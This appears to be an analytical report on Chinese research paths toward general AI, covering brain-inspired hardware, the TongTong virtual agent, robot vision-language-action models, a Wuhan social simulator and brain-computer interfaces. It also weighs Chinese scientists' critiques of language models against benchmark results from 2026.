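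Zeng's team has used the BrainCog platform to model perception, decision-making, reasoning, movement and social cognition, and to simulate animal brains. These abilities are mostly modeled separately. The team aims to combine them in a single system called BORN, a much harder task than modeling each one. Researchers have mostly used different tests for BrainCog and LLMs, so the scores are little help in judging which approach is closer to general AI.

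### Darwin Monkey: a computer with two billion neurons

SpikingBrain's developers could measure its energy use directly if neuromorphic chips were common. Zhejiang University has built one of the largest neuromorphic computers, Darwin Monkey, also known as Wukong. According to the university's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025), it has 15 servers with 64 Darwin-III chips each. Each chip supports about 2.35 million spiking neurons, for a total of about 2.26 billion. The machine typically uses 2,000 watts, about as much as an electric kettle.

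The university says the number of neurons approaches that of a macaque's brain, although a common estimate for the macaque is about six billion. The number of connections falls much further short. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* reports more than 100 billion synapses, or around 50 per neuron, while a neuron in a real brain typically has thousands.

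Darwin Monkey's developers have shown that they can connect 960 chips and run software on them. The university says the machine can run a brain-inspired version of DeepSeek's LLM and simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques. It gives no benchmark scores for the LLM and does not say how much energy a GPU would use for the same job. A simulation with as many neurons as a mouse does not necessarily behave like a mouse. The university calls the machine a "stepping stone" to AGI, but this is an untested aim.

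*中国科学院院士张旭：类脑智能有望5年内走进千家万户* (冀, 2026), an interview with the neuroscientist Zhang Xu, predicts in its title that brain-inspired AI could reach ordinary homes within five years. Zhang said a human brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, while an AI system of the same size needs 8 megawatts. If Darwin Monkey could grow to 86 billion neurons at the same power per neuron, it would need about 76 kilowatts, far less than 8 megawatts but about 3,800 times what the brain uses. Artificial neurons are also much simpler than real ones, so these comparisons are a poor guide to how much power a given amount of thinking needs.

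Zhang also said brain-inspired AI is transparent and avoids hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs present as fact. SpikingBrain gives no reason to expect either benefit, because it still predicts the next token using weights inherited from an ordinary LLM. Zhang helps set up brain-inspired AI companies and so has an interest in the technology's success. But Zhang also said that developers must build real products to test the theoretical advantages, and those tests would provide the evidence most needed.

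### BIGAI and the virtual child

BIGAI models what a mind does more than how neurons do it. The institute opened in 2020 with state backing and recruited about 30 leading scientists trained in the United States and Britain. According to CSET, it chose not to build very large language models and adopted the slogan "small data, big task".

Developers usually collect huge amounts of data and train a model on a narrow task, such as predicting the next word. Zhu Songchun instead wants to build agents that learn many tasks from little data. A small child sees far less text than an LLM but learns to do many things in an unfamiliar room, such as finding a toy, working out what a parent wants and asking for help. Zhu's theory is that an agent can learn this way too if it has a general structure for understanding the world and its own reasons to act.

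The theory divides the agent into a system of abilities, which includes its knowledge of physical and social rules, and a system of values, such as bodily needs, curiosity or a liking for order. The agent compares the situation with its values, predicts what its possible actions would achieve, and picks the action with the highest expected value. It can therefore set itself tasks without an instruction.

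Suppose, for example, that an agent gains 5 points for a tidy room and loses 1 point for each step it takes. Straightening a crooked picture three steps away is worth 5 − 3 = 2 points, so the agent does it. If it also had to take three more steps to fetch a stool, the job would be worth −1 and the agent would leave the picture alone. If its designers raised the value of a tidy room to 8 points, it would fetch the stool. They can change the agent's behaviour by changing its values, without writing a rule about pictures.

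BIGAI presented an agent of this kind, TongTong, in Beijing in January 2024. TongTong is a virtual girl in a simulated home. In BIGAI's demonstrations, TongTong straightened a crooked picture, fetched a stool when the picture was too high to reach, and found a towel to wipe up spilled milk. BIGAI compared its abilities to those of a child of three or four.

These demonstrations show an agent choosing and completing sensible tasks in a virtual world that its developers built. The comparison with a three-year-old is much harder to support, because a child of that age can cope with a strange house, a broken toy or a joke. A few successful scenes don't show how often the agent would fail in situations its developers had not prepared, and a virtual world removes much of the difficulty of seeing and handling real objects.

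In *The Tong Test* (2023), Peng, Han and colleagues, including Zhu, set out BIGAI's proposal for testing such claims. They argue that most AI tests consist of fixed tasks, which developers can train for. The Tong Test would instead place an agent in a changing virtual world that can generate an unlimited number of physical and social tasks. It would grade the agent's abilities and values on five levels. The agent would have to understand cause and effect, set its own tasks and learn what people value.

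The Tong Test's unlimited tasks are an improvement because an agent can't memorise the answers. Its emphasis on values is more debatable. A system that did every job well but never started one unprompted would score poorly, though many people would call it general AI. The test also assumes Zhu's theory that intelligence needs a body and values, so a low score for an LLM might reflect only its different design.

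The 2023 article is a proposal and reports no scores for TongTong, children or LLMs. To support the comparison with a three-year-old, BIGAI would need to give TongTong and a group of children the same unfamiliar tasks and publish how often each succeeded. It could also let an LLM control the same virtual body in the same rooms. If someone outside BIGAI chose the tasks and TongTong did as well as the LLM after learning from far less data, that would be good evidence for "small data, big task".

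## How are robots, simulated cities and brain interfaces meant to lead to general AI?

BIGAI gave TongTong a virtual body because Zhu Songchun thinks intelligence develops through acting in a world. Many leading Chinese scientists agree and want to apply the idea to real robots. Zhu has also extended it to a simulated city. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are meant to work differently, by using a computer to extend the general intelligence a person already has.

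### The argument for a body

The argument for embodied AI starts from the fact that an LLM learns about objects such as cups from people's writing and photographs, without ever handling them. Hannas and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber as saying that words in an LLM "are not grounded in experiences of the real world". The model has to infer what "heavy" means from the words around it, which can lead to misunderstanding.

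A robot can learn by trying things, and can keep producing new data as it does. If it grips a full cup too loosely, it drops the cup and can then adjust its grip. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, who describes this as a closed loop in which an AI "brain" with hands and feet predicts what an action will do, acts, and learns from the result. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, adds that existing data, however vast, contain only what people have already expressed.

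Supporters expect this feedback to give words meaning. After lifting thousands of objects, a robot could connect "heavy" with the force its arm needed, and apply the idea to new objects. Supporters also expect the robot to hallucinate less, because the results of its actions would reveal its mistakes, and to acquire social skills by working with people.

The step from good feedback to general intelligence is the hardest to defend. A robot gets feedback only on what it tries, so it could master lifting without learning any law or chemistry. Crabs also get plenty of feedback from the physical world without developing general intelligence. Hannas and colleagues subtitled their study "A Path to AGI", but near the end they concede that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI" and might only make robots more useful. They credit this point to Riesenhuber as well. His two views are compatible,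 since a body could be necessary for general intelligence without being enough.

The term "embodied AI" is also very broad. Hannas and colleagues apply it to drones, self-driving cars and household appliances, and Beijing's Haidian District includes interaction with virtual environments. Progress in embodied AI could therefore mean only that a household appliance, such as a vacuum cleaner, has improved.

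Qian suggests the theory is also popular in China because it suits Chinese companies, which have less computing power than their American rivals but a much stronger manufacturing base. That gives them an incentive to favour a route where robots matter more than chips. This incentive makes the theory's popularity weaker evidence that it is true.

### How a robot turns pictures into movement

LingBot-VLA, which the Chinese company Ant Group released in January 2026, is a good example of the current technology. Ant presented it as a step towards AGI, according to Qian. "VLA" stands for vision-language-action. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, describe how the model turns an instruction such as "stack the bowls" into movement:

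1. Three cameras, usually one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, photograph the scene.
2. Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model trained on text and images, processes the pictures and the instruction.
3. A second network, the "action expert", combines the result with the current position of the robot's joints.
4. The action expert produces the next 50 movements as a block.
5. The robot carries them out, and the model starts again with new pictures.

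The action expert uses a method called flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually shifts them towards a suitable movement. In training, the developers take a correct movement A from a recording and some random noise ε, and mix them in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

A(s) = sA + (1 − s)ε

The network receives this mixture with the pictures and the instruction, and has to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the correct movement. For example, if the correct value for a joint is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the halfway mixture is 0.2 and the direction is 1.2.

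When the robot is in use, the correct movement isn't known, so the model starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. Starting from −0.4, ten steps of 0.12 would bring the joint to 0.8. The model does this for every joint and all 50 movements together, which helps keep the motion smooth.

### How well it works

The developers trained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of recordings of people operating two-armed robots by remote control. After giving it 130 demonstrations of each of 100 tabletop tasks, they tested it on those tasks with four kinds of robot. It completed the task within three minutes in 16.9 percent of trials, compared with 13.0 percent for π0.5, a leading American model. On average, LingBot-VLA got about a third of the way through a task.

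LingBot-VLA did much better in a simulator, where it succeeded in 88.6 percent of trials on 50 other tasks. Because the tasks were different and the developers trained the model separately for each test, the difference doesn't measure how much skill a robot loses outside simulation. That would require running the same tasks in both settings. But simulated scores are a poor guide to real performance, and some are already close to the maximum. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 simulated trials for another model.

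Real robots can do well on narrow tasks. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model succeeded in 92.5 percent of trials on short, familiar one-arm jobs, such as stacking cubes, and in 72 percent of trials on two-arm jobs. Scores are lower on broader tests. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 33.6 percent on 11 real tasks from a public benchmark, compared with 12.7 percent for π0.5.

Ant's team described a second version of its model in *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026). The team trained it on 60,000 hours of data and compared it with the original on nine tasks with each of two robots. The table shows the average success rates and the rates for some of the individual tasks.

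| Robot and task | LingBot-VLA | LingBot-VLA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AgileX, average of nine tasks | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| AgileX, take a keychain from a drawer | 60% | 100% |
| AgileX, sort blocks by size | 10% | 0% |
| Galaxea, average of nine tasks | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Galaxea, take a keychain from a drawer | 0% | 0% |
| Galaxea, replace a paper roll | 0% | 40% |
| Galaxea, take a bowl out of a microwave | 100% | 30% |

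The task scores are all multiples of ten, so each task was probably tried ten times. If so, the new model, with triple the training data and an improved design, had four more successes in 90 trials on one robot and no more on the other. In January the team had found that success rose steadily as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The new test is too small to show whether that trend has continued, but it does show that performance depends heavily on the robot's body, since the new model always retrieved the keychain with one robot and never with the other.

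The new model also did worse when its surroundings changed slightly. It put groceries in a refrigerator in nine of 15 trials under familiar conditions, but in only two when the team moved the robot's starting position by up to 10 centimetres and used unfamiliar fruit and an unfamiliar bottle. General AI would also have to cope with unfamiliar tasks.

These results give little evidence about whether embodiment leads to general intelligence, because LingBot-VLA hardly uses the loop that Zhang Peng described. It starts with a model trained on text and pictures, then learns to imitate recordings of human-controlled robots rather than learning from its own mistakes. For a fair test, developers would let a robot learn from its own attempts, then check whether it had improved at tasks it hadn't practised.

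### The cost of robot data

LLM developers found trillions of words already on the internet, but people have to make most robot data by hand. A robot centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers who produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, or about 500 each, according to Guangming Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). A robotics centre in Shanghai aimed to collect ten million pieces by the end of 2025, which would take the Wuhan trainers about 500 days at their current rate, if the two centres count pieces in the same way.

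Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) describes trainers at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, also in Wuhan, who wear virtual-reality headsets and guide robots through housework. A staff member said the robots were "still in their learning phase" and might serve households once the centre had enough data.

The LingBot-VLA 2.0 team collected about 90,000 hours of robot data, equal to 45 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, but kept only 50,000 hours after checking the quality. It added 10,000 hours of video showing people's hands from their own viewpoint, which is cheaper to collect because it needs no robot. Robots could eventually collect data while doing paid work, and China could make many of them, but they first have to be good enough for someone to buy.

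### State plans for embodied AI

State support for embodied AI began well before Premier Li Qiang included it in the government's 2025 work report. In May 2023 Beijing's city government listed embodied intelligence among the "new paths" in a set of measures to promote general AI. That November the industry ministry called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large models. Under its plan for 2025 to 2027, Beijing's city government aims to develop more than 100 key technologies and deploy about 10,000 robots. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee named embodied intelligence as a priority for faster development. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions it in the same sentence as exploring paths to general AI.

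The most explicit link to AGI is a grading guide that China's National Library of Standards issued in October 2024. It covers perception, cognition, decision-making, autonomy and generalisation, and its top grade, G5, is AGI. In the guide, AGI is evidently the natural end point of embodied AI. But the scale has no budget or deadline, and officials can use it to compare ordinary robots. Qian thinks the state's interest in robots probably has more to do with China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce.

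### The Wuhan platform

Wuhan has the most ambitious project to combine these ideas. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the city as a test bed for an alternative path to AGI, with plans to extend it across China. It discusses two efforts, a computing platform for industry and a simulator of society.

CASIA and Huawei announced the platform in 2021. It runs at a computing centre whose capacity had grown from 100 to 400 petaflops by September 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). The centre hosts Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data with a claimed 100 billion parameters. It reportedly served 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 applications.

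Hannas and colleagues stress that the developers want a system that can "evolve" in complex environments, but so far the platform looks much like a cloud service that supplies a large model to local businesses. Its research institute also does practical work unrelated to AGI claims. In November 2025 it opened a joint studio to simulate rivers and water resources, according to Wuhan University's *WHU and Wuhan AI Research launch AI-enhanced watershed simulator studio* (2025).

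### The simulated city

The second effort comes from the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Peking University leads and where Zhu is chief scientist. In October 2024 the institute launched version 1.0 of its "large-scale social simulator". It models Optics Valley, a high-tech district of Wuhan, using anonymised data on 1.18 million people. These details come from a feature in *Science*, which the institute reposted as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025).

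The simulator contains agents that represent citizens, organisations such as companies and schools, and governments. Like TongTong, each has a way of thinking, a set of abilities and its own values. (The feature also says that TongTong "grew" from a three-year-old to a six-year-old by 2025, but gives no test scores.)

A developer's project page, *Large Social Simulator*, roughly describes how the simulator works. The software uses records of people's movements to infer what they value, such as speed, safety or convenience. It then predicts how they would move under different conditions or policies. For instance, if the records showed that commuters accept longer journeys to avoid changing trains, the simulator might predict how many would take a slow but direct bus. According to the page, more details will follow.

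Zhu told the Global Times that the simulator could help manage very large cities, for example by monitoring population flow. Zhu also sees it as a step towards AGI, because agents would learn to cooperate and handle crises as members of a society.

Hannas and colleagues go further, describing an AI that would manage people's behaviour and grow more intelligent by interacting with the people it governs. The developers do want a tool for governing, but the agents they describe interact with each other in a digital copy of the city. They give no example of the simulator making a decision in Wuhan or learning from residents' reactions to one. Supporters of embodied AI object that text provides only second-hand experience, and the same objection would apply to these agents if they learn only inside a model that their developers built.

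There is little evidence from anyone outside the project. The *Science* feature quotes only Zhu and Lu Peng, whom it introduces as a collaborator and the president of an Asian simulation association. A conference programme, CCF's *Large-Scale Agent-Driven Social Simulation*, also lists Lu (spelled "Lv Peng") as a vice president of the PKU-Wuhan institute. Researchers from Peking University visited the institute and a pilot neighbourhood in September 2025, but the university's *Professor Wang Dong's Research Team Conducts Survey in Wuhan* (2025) reports no results.

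In June 2026 Optics Valley announced a plan to invest more than 1 billion yuan in AI agents over three years, according to People's Daily Online's *中国光谷、今後3年間で10億元超を投じAIエージェント経済を育成へ* (2026). The plan is meant to attract AI agent businesses, so it isn't evidence that the simulator works.

Hannas and colleagues also cite a simulator at Tsinghua University as a sign that the Wuhan project is becoming national. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes that simulator, whose simulated people run on LLMs, whereas the PKU-Wuhan team presents its own agents as fundamentally different from LLMs. Tsinghua supports the Wuhan project, but good results from one simulator would not show that the other works.

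The Tsinghua team says its test results closely matched reality in four cases, including the spread of inflammatory messages and people's behaviour during hurricanes. Checking such agents is still difficult, and *LLM-driven Multi-agent Social Network Simulation* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's current challenges.

Before a new metro line opens, the Wuhan team could publish its simulator's traffic prediction, then compare it with the actual traffic and with a simple forecast based on past openings. If the simulator were repeatedly more accurate than the simple forecast, it would be a useful planning tool. It would count as progress towards general AI only if its agents could also solve problems unlike those in their training.

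### Connecting brains to computers

The difficulty with BCIs is getting a clear signal from the brain without surgery. Scalp electrodes are the usual non-invasive method, but the skull blurs together the activity of huge numbers of nerve cells. Invasive BCIs, with electrodes inside the skull, give a clearer signal but carry the risks of surgery. A team at Nankai University in Tianjin has developed a compromise that reaches the brain through the jugular vein.

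One of the fastest methods of reading brain signals from the scalp uses a screen of squares that each flicker at a different rate. When the user looks at one, the visual part of the brain responds at the same rate, and the computer detects that rhythm and selects the square. The method works out where someone is looking, which is far easier than reading a thought. Tsinghua University was the first in China to use it, according to Hannas and colleagues.

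Engineers measure the speed of a BCI in bits per second. One correct choice from N equally likely squares conveys log₂N bits, so a choice from 100 squares conveys 6.6 bits. In 2017 a Chinese team set a record of 6.3 bits a second for BCIs that record from the scalp, or about one such choice every second. Tianjin University's system had 100 squares in 2019 and more than 200 in 2023. Doubling the number of squares adds only one bit per choice, and the gain disappears if the user takes longer or makes more mistakes.

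By the same measure, a typist who hits four keys a second on a 32-key keyboard conveys 20 bits a second. Implants have not removed this limit. In 2024 the American company Neuralink reported that its first user had reached 8 bits a second when controlling a cursor, while its engineers reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. That speed can be life-changing for someone who is paralysed, but for a healthy person a mouse is faster and doesn't require surgery.

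Hannas and colleagues conclude that China has "realistic pathways" to using brain-computer interfaces to enhance healthy people's mental abilities, and they rate its research as comparable with American and British work. Their examples show technical skill, but most are far from enhancement. Fudan University developed a wireless chip that its researchers had tested on mice. Zhejiang University was implanting electrodes in monkeys by 2012, and a centre in Shanghai wants to treat depression with implants.

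Human trials have also aimed to restore lost abilities. In June 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' brain research centre in Shanghai announced that a man who had lost all four limbs could play chess and racing games with an implant. The implant let him control a computer but did not improve his skill at chess.

To merge a mind with a machine, engineers would also have to send detailed information into the brain. Existing stimulators can change a patient's movement or mood, but nobody knows how to write a chess opening or a new language into someone's memory. A faster connection would only partly help, because the user would still have to understand what the computer sent.

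Monitoring people is much easier. A headset that checks every ten seconds whether a driver is alert or drowsy needs to send only 0.1 bits a second, far below the 2017 record. Hannas and colleagues expect practical uses such as monitoring attention and detecting moods to arrive well before BCIs contribute to general AI.

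## Were Chinese scientists right that language models cannot reach general AI?

Supporters of brain-inspired models, robots and simulated cities often say they pursue them because LLMs cannot reach general AI, at least not alone. Several Chinese scientists made this argument when LLMs still struggled with mathematics, so their criticisms can be checked against later results. LLM-based systems have since overcome some of the weaknesses that critics thought most basic, but they still learn little after training and are poor at physical work.

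### How CSET collected the criticisms

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes ten senior Chinese scientists from interviews, speeches and articles found online. The paper gives no criteria for choosing these ten. Their statements date from October 2022 to July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024.

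The team also searched CSET's merged corpus for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and LLMs. They found 35, and a web search added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. A specialist then read the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

These papers show that Chinese scientists work on the weaknesses of LLMs. They can't show how many scientists doubt the whole approach, because the team didn't report the arguments in the other 39 papers. A scientist who works on a flaw may also think it can be fixed. The 24 include a survey of how LLMs learn from examples in a prompt, and an article on the new research that ChatGPT makes possible in economics. Another, on controlling what a language model writes, lists Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin as authors. Tang founded Zhipu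 and Yang later founded Moonshot, two of China's leading LLM companies.

The sample also relies on people the team had already quoted. Zhu Songchun is an author of at least six of the 24 papers and Zeng Yi of at least two. The team reasonably takes this overlap as a sign that the scientists meant what they said in public, but the overlap adds little evidence that other scientists agree. Sorting all 63 papers into optimistic, sceptical and neutral would have measured opinion better. The team's conclusion, that "an influential part" of China's AI community shares Western critics' misgivings, is modest enough for the evidence to support it.

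### From "dead end" to "scale, plus something else"

The scientists disagree about how much LLMs can contribute.

| Scientist | Role | View of LLMs | What else general AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | Director of BIGAI | Making them bigger cannot produce general AI | A cognitive architecture, causal reasoning and values |
| Zeng Yi | Head of a brain-inspired AI laboratory at CASIA | Only AI that mirrors the brain and its evolution will be truly meaningful | Spiking networks modelled on the brain |
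| Zhang Yaqin | Dean at Tsinghua and former president of Baidu | They compute inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world | Physical principles and structured knowledge |
| Huang Tiejun | Founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | One of three routes, and more scale will keep helping | Brain-inspired AI, a body and live data from several senses |
| Tang Jie | Tsinghua professor and founder of Zhipu | Scaling has a long way to go but guarantees nothing | A body and ideas from the brain |

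Zhu rejects LLMs most plainly as a path to general AI, comparing China's LLM developers to people climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. Zeng's quoted statement is nearly as strong, but it dates from the month before ChatGPT came out, so it is more an argument for copying the brain than a judgment of today's LLMs. Huang and Tang expect LLMs to keep improving and want to add to them.

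Tang is an odd person to list among the critics. His company, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), had a market value of more than HK$1 trillion in June 2026, according to 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026). In a letter to staff that July, he called AGI the company's destination and named three things to work on next, none of which needs a robot: long tasks, autonomous systems of agents, and AI that improves itself. But he hasn't given up on AI with a body. 科创板日报's *智谱首席科学家唐杰:将推进多模态感统技术 助力AI具身智能落地物理场景* (2026) reports a January speech in which he proposed both to keep scaling known methods and to develop AI that combines several senses.

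Other companies are hedging too. 钛媒体's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is building a very large LLM alongside a "world model", which predicts how its surroundings will change.

### Mathematics and reasoning

Zhu said that LLMs lack causal and mathematical reasoning, and Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University, called their logic weak. Hannas and colleagues themselves went further, writing that LLMs had no core "reasoning engine" and that step-by-step methods like o1's improved results without solving this problem.

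The mathematical part of this criticism is now out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if the idea came from him, the agents carried out a very long piece of reasoning.

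A second result surprised the experts. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier explained that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

In July 2026, Zhu still thought that scaling doesn't produce general ability, and he compared it to giving a student piles of exam papers in advance (interview in 晓静, 2026, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*). That is a fair worry about tests whose questions resemble the training data, but it can't explain the proof of a result that nobody had proved before.

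Recent test scores also count against Hannas and colleagues' idea that good memory hides poor reasoning. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) tests AI models on a version of Humanity's Last Exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, got 78 percent of the reasoning questions and 58 percent of the knowledge questions right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 78 and 50 percent. The two sets may not be equally hard, but reasoning is no longer the obvious weak spot.

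Causal reasoning is harder to judge, since proving a theorem doesn't require a model to work out what caused an event.

### Abstraction

Hannas and colleagues cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as evidence that LLMs were bad at unfamiliar tasks. ARC is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. People solved about 80 percent of the puzzles on average, and the best AI systems solved about 30 percent.

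The test's designers later made a harder version. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it. Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the solver in an unfamiliar environment where it must work out what to do. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people could solve every environment at launch, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also from November, gives 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

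The critics were right that models failed at new puzzles people found easy, and models failed in the same way on ARC-AGI-3. But the critics were wrong to treat the failure as permanent, since the models caught up within about eight months. Developers may have trained the models on similar puzzles, so models will probably score low at first on the next new test too.

### Hallucination, learning and the physical world

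Other criticisms have held up better. Hannas and colleagues argued that hallucination is inherent in LLMs because they generalise from their training data without storing facts separately. In a test run by Artificial Analysis, a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for declining to answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best score in October 2026 was 48. That could mean 48 right answers in 100 and no wrong ones, or 74 right and 26 wrong. So even the best model often lacks the answer or gets it wrong, but the score doesn't show how often it makes things up.

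Continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills during use, also remains a problem. Zheng had complained that LLMs forget old skills when they learn new ones, and Hannas and colleagues had complained that developers can't easily add lasting knowledge without retraining. An LLM agent can save notes in a file and read them later, but this is closer to keeping a record than to learning a skill. Tang, who has good reason to be optimistic about LLMs, wrote in May 2026 that long tasks would require models to learn continually and judge their own work, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026).

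The same article quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that an AI with only the information of Einstein's time clearly could not yet derive general relativity, and that something was missing. The autumn's proofs don't settle this, because they answered questions that mathematicians had already stated precisely, whereas Einstein had to work out which question to ask.

LingBot-VLA's low scores on real robots showed that Zhang Yaqin's complaint about the physical world also still holds. According to 机器之心 (2026), in *世界模型到底是什么？*, the Chinese AI researcher Zhu Jun and colleagues have proposed five levels for world models and say that existing systems have touched only the first three. Their own model, Motus2, lets a robot predict the consequences of an action before trying it. They trained it mostly on about 130,000 hours of first-person recordings from people, with just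 over 100 hours of robot movements, so a shortage of robot data may matter less in future.

Zhang also called LLMs inefficient, and they still are. If all 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of non-stop work.

### Did text prediction succeed on its own?

The critics can reasonably reply that the results in mathematics and abstraction didn't come just from enlarging a text predictor. Developers now train their models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. They also give models tools, such as software for running code, and let groups of agents work for hours or days.

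These additions make a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on Artificial Analysis's main index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task cost ten times as much. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 100 percent with another. Neither model changed in size, so Zhu's narrowest claim, that adding parameters to existing models would not produce general AI, could still be true.

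Tang reached a similar conclusion from inside the industry. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Tang decided that developers had nearly exhausted the chatbot approach, and he moved Zhipu's resources to coding and reasoning.

But this reply defends only part of the critique. Hannas and colleagues had considered step-by-step reasoning and thought it would not be enough. They also said that adding images, video and sound did not fundamentally improve a model's intelligence. And most of the additions that worked were not the ones the Chinese critics had asked for, since OpenAI's mathematical agents worked without a body, spiking neurons or a childlike system of values.

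Reinforcement learning is a borderline case of brain-inspired AI. Hannas and colleagues say it models how the brain learns from rewards, and they count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which used it, as a success for brain-inspired AI. By that standard, the leading American companies are doing brain-inspired AI too, which removes much of the contrast with China.

The remaining dispute is about what counts as general. In the July 2026 interview, Zhu accepted that LLMs are useful for conversation, writing and programming, but held to the standard behind the Tong Test, that real AGI must set its own tasks and act from values. Zhu (2026), in *朱松纯两万字演讲*, argued that intelligence comes from within and is not a passive fitting of outside data. This makes Zhu's position hard to refute with test scores, but it also means that BIGAI's virtual child could partly meet the standard while being far less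 capable than today's LLMs. For most economic or military purposes, a system's abilities matter more than whether it sets its own tasks.

The claim that progress was running out has held up worst. In May 2026, Caixin's commentary *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* said the "brute-force era" was hitting a wall. In November, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's capabilities index and beaten the earlier trend.

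### How far behind are China's LLMs?

Hannas and colleagues thought that China's wider range of research might give it an advantage in reaching general AI, just as state investment gave it one in solar panels. So far, the Chinese systems that do best on general tests are also LLMs, and they trail the American ones.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has about three trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of July's K3. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and said it rivalled models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private.

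*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, by finding when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. By that date, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

The number grows by one every day until a better open-weight model appears. It was 64 when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and would have been 52 on the day Moonshot announced the model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the United States in open-weight models.

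Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI compares Chinese models with American ones on its own index, and *How far behind are open models?* compares open models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
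| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private tests | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private tests matters because a developer can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, published on 26 October, the commentator 佘 (2026) celebrated news that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's index from 12 points to 3. The next day Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, with 60 percent of the score coming from tests with private questions or answers. K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the leader 58, so the gap was 12 points again.

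The new version also covers different subjects, so secrecy may not explain the whole change. K3.1 Pro's results are very uneven. It came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67 percent, but scored only 34 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 32 on the whole index, below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

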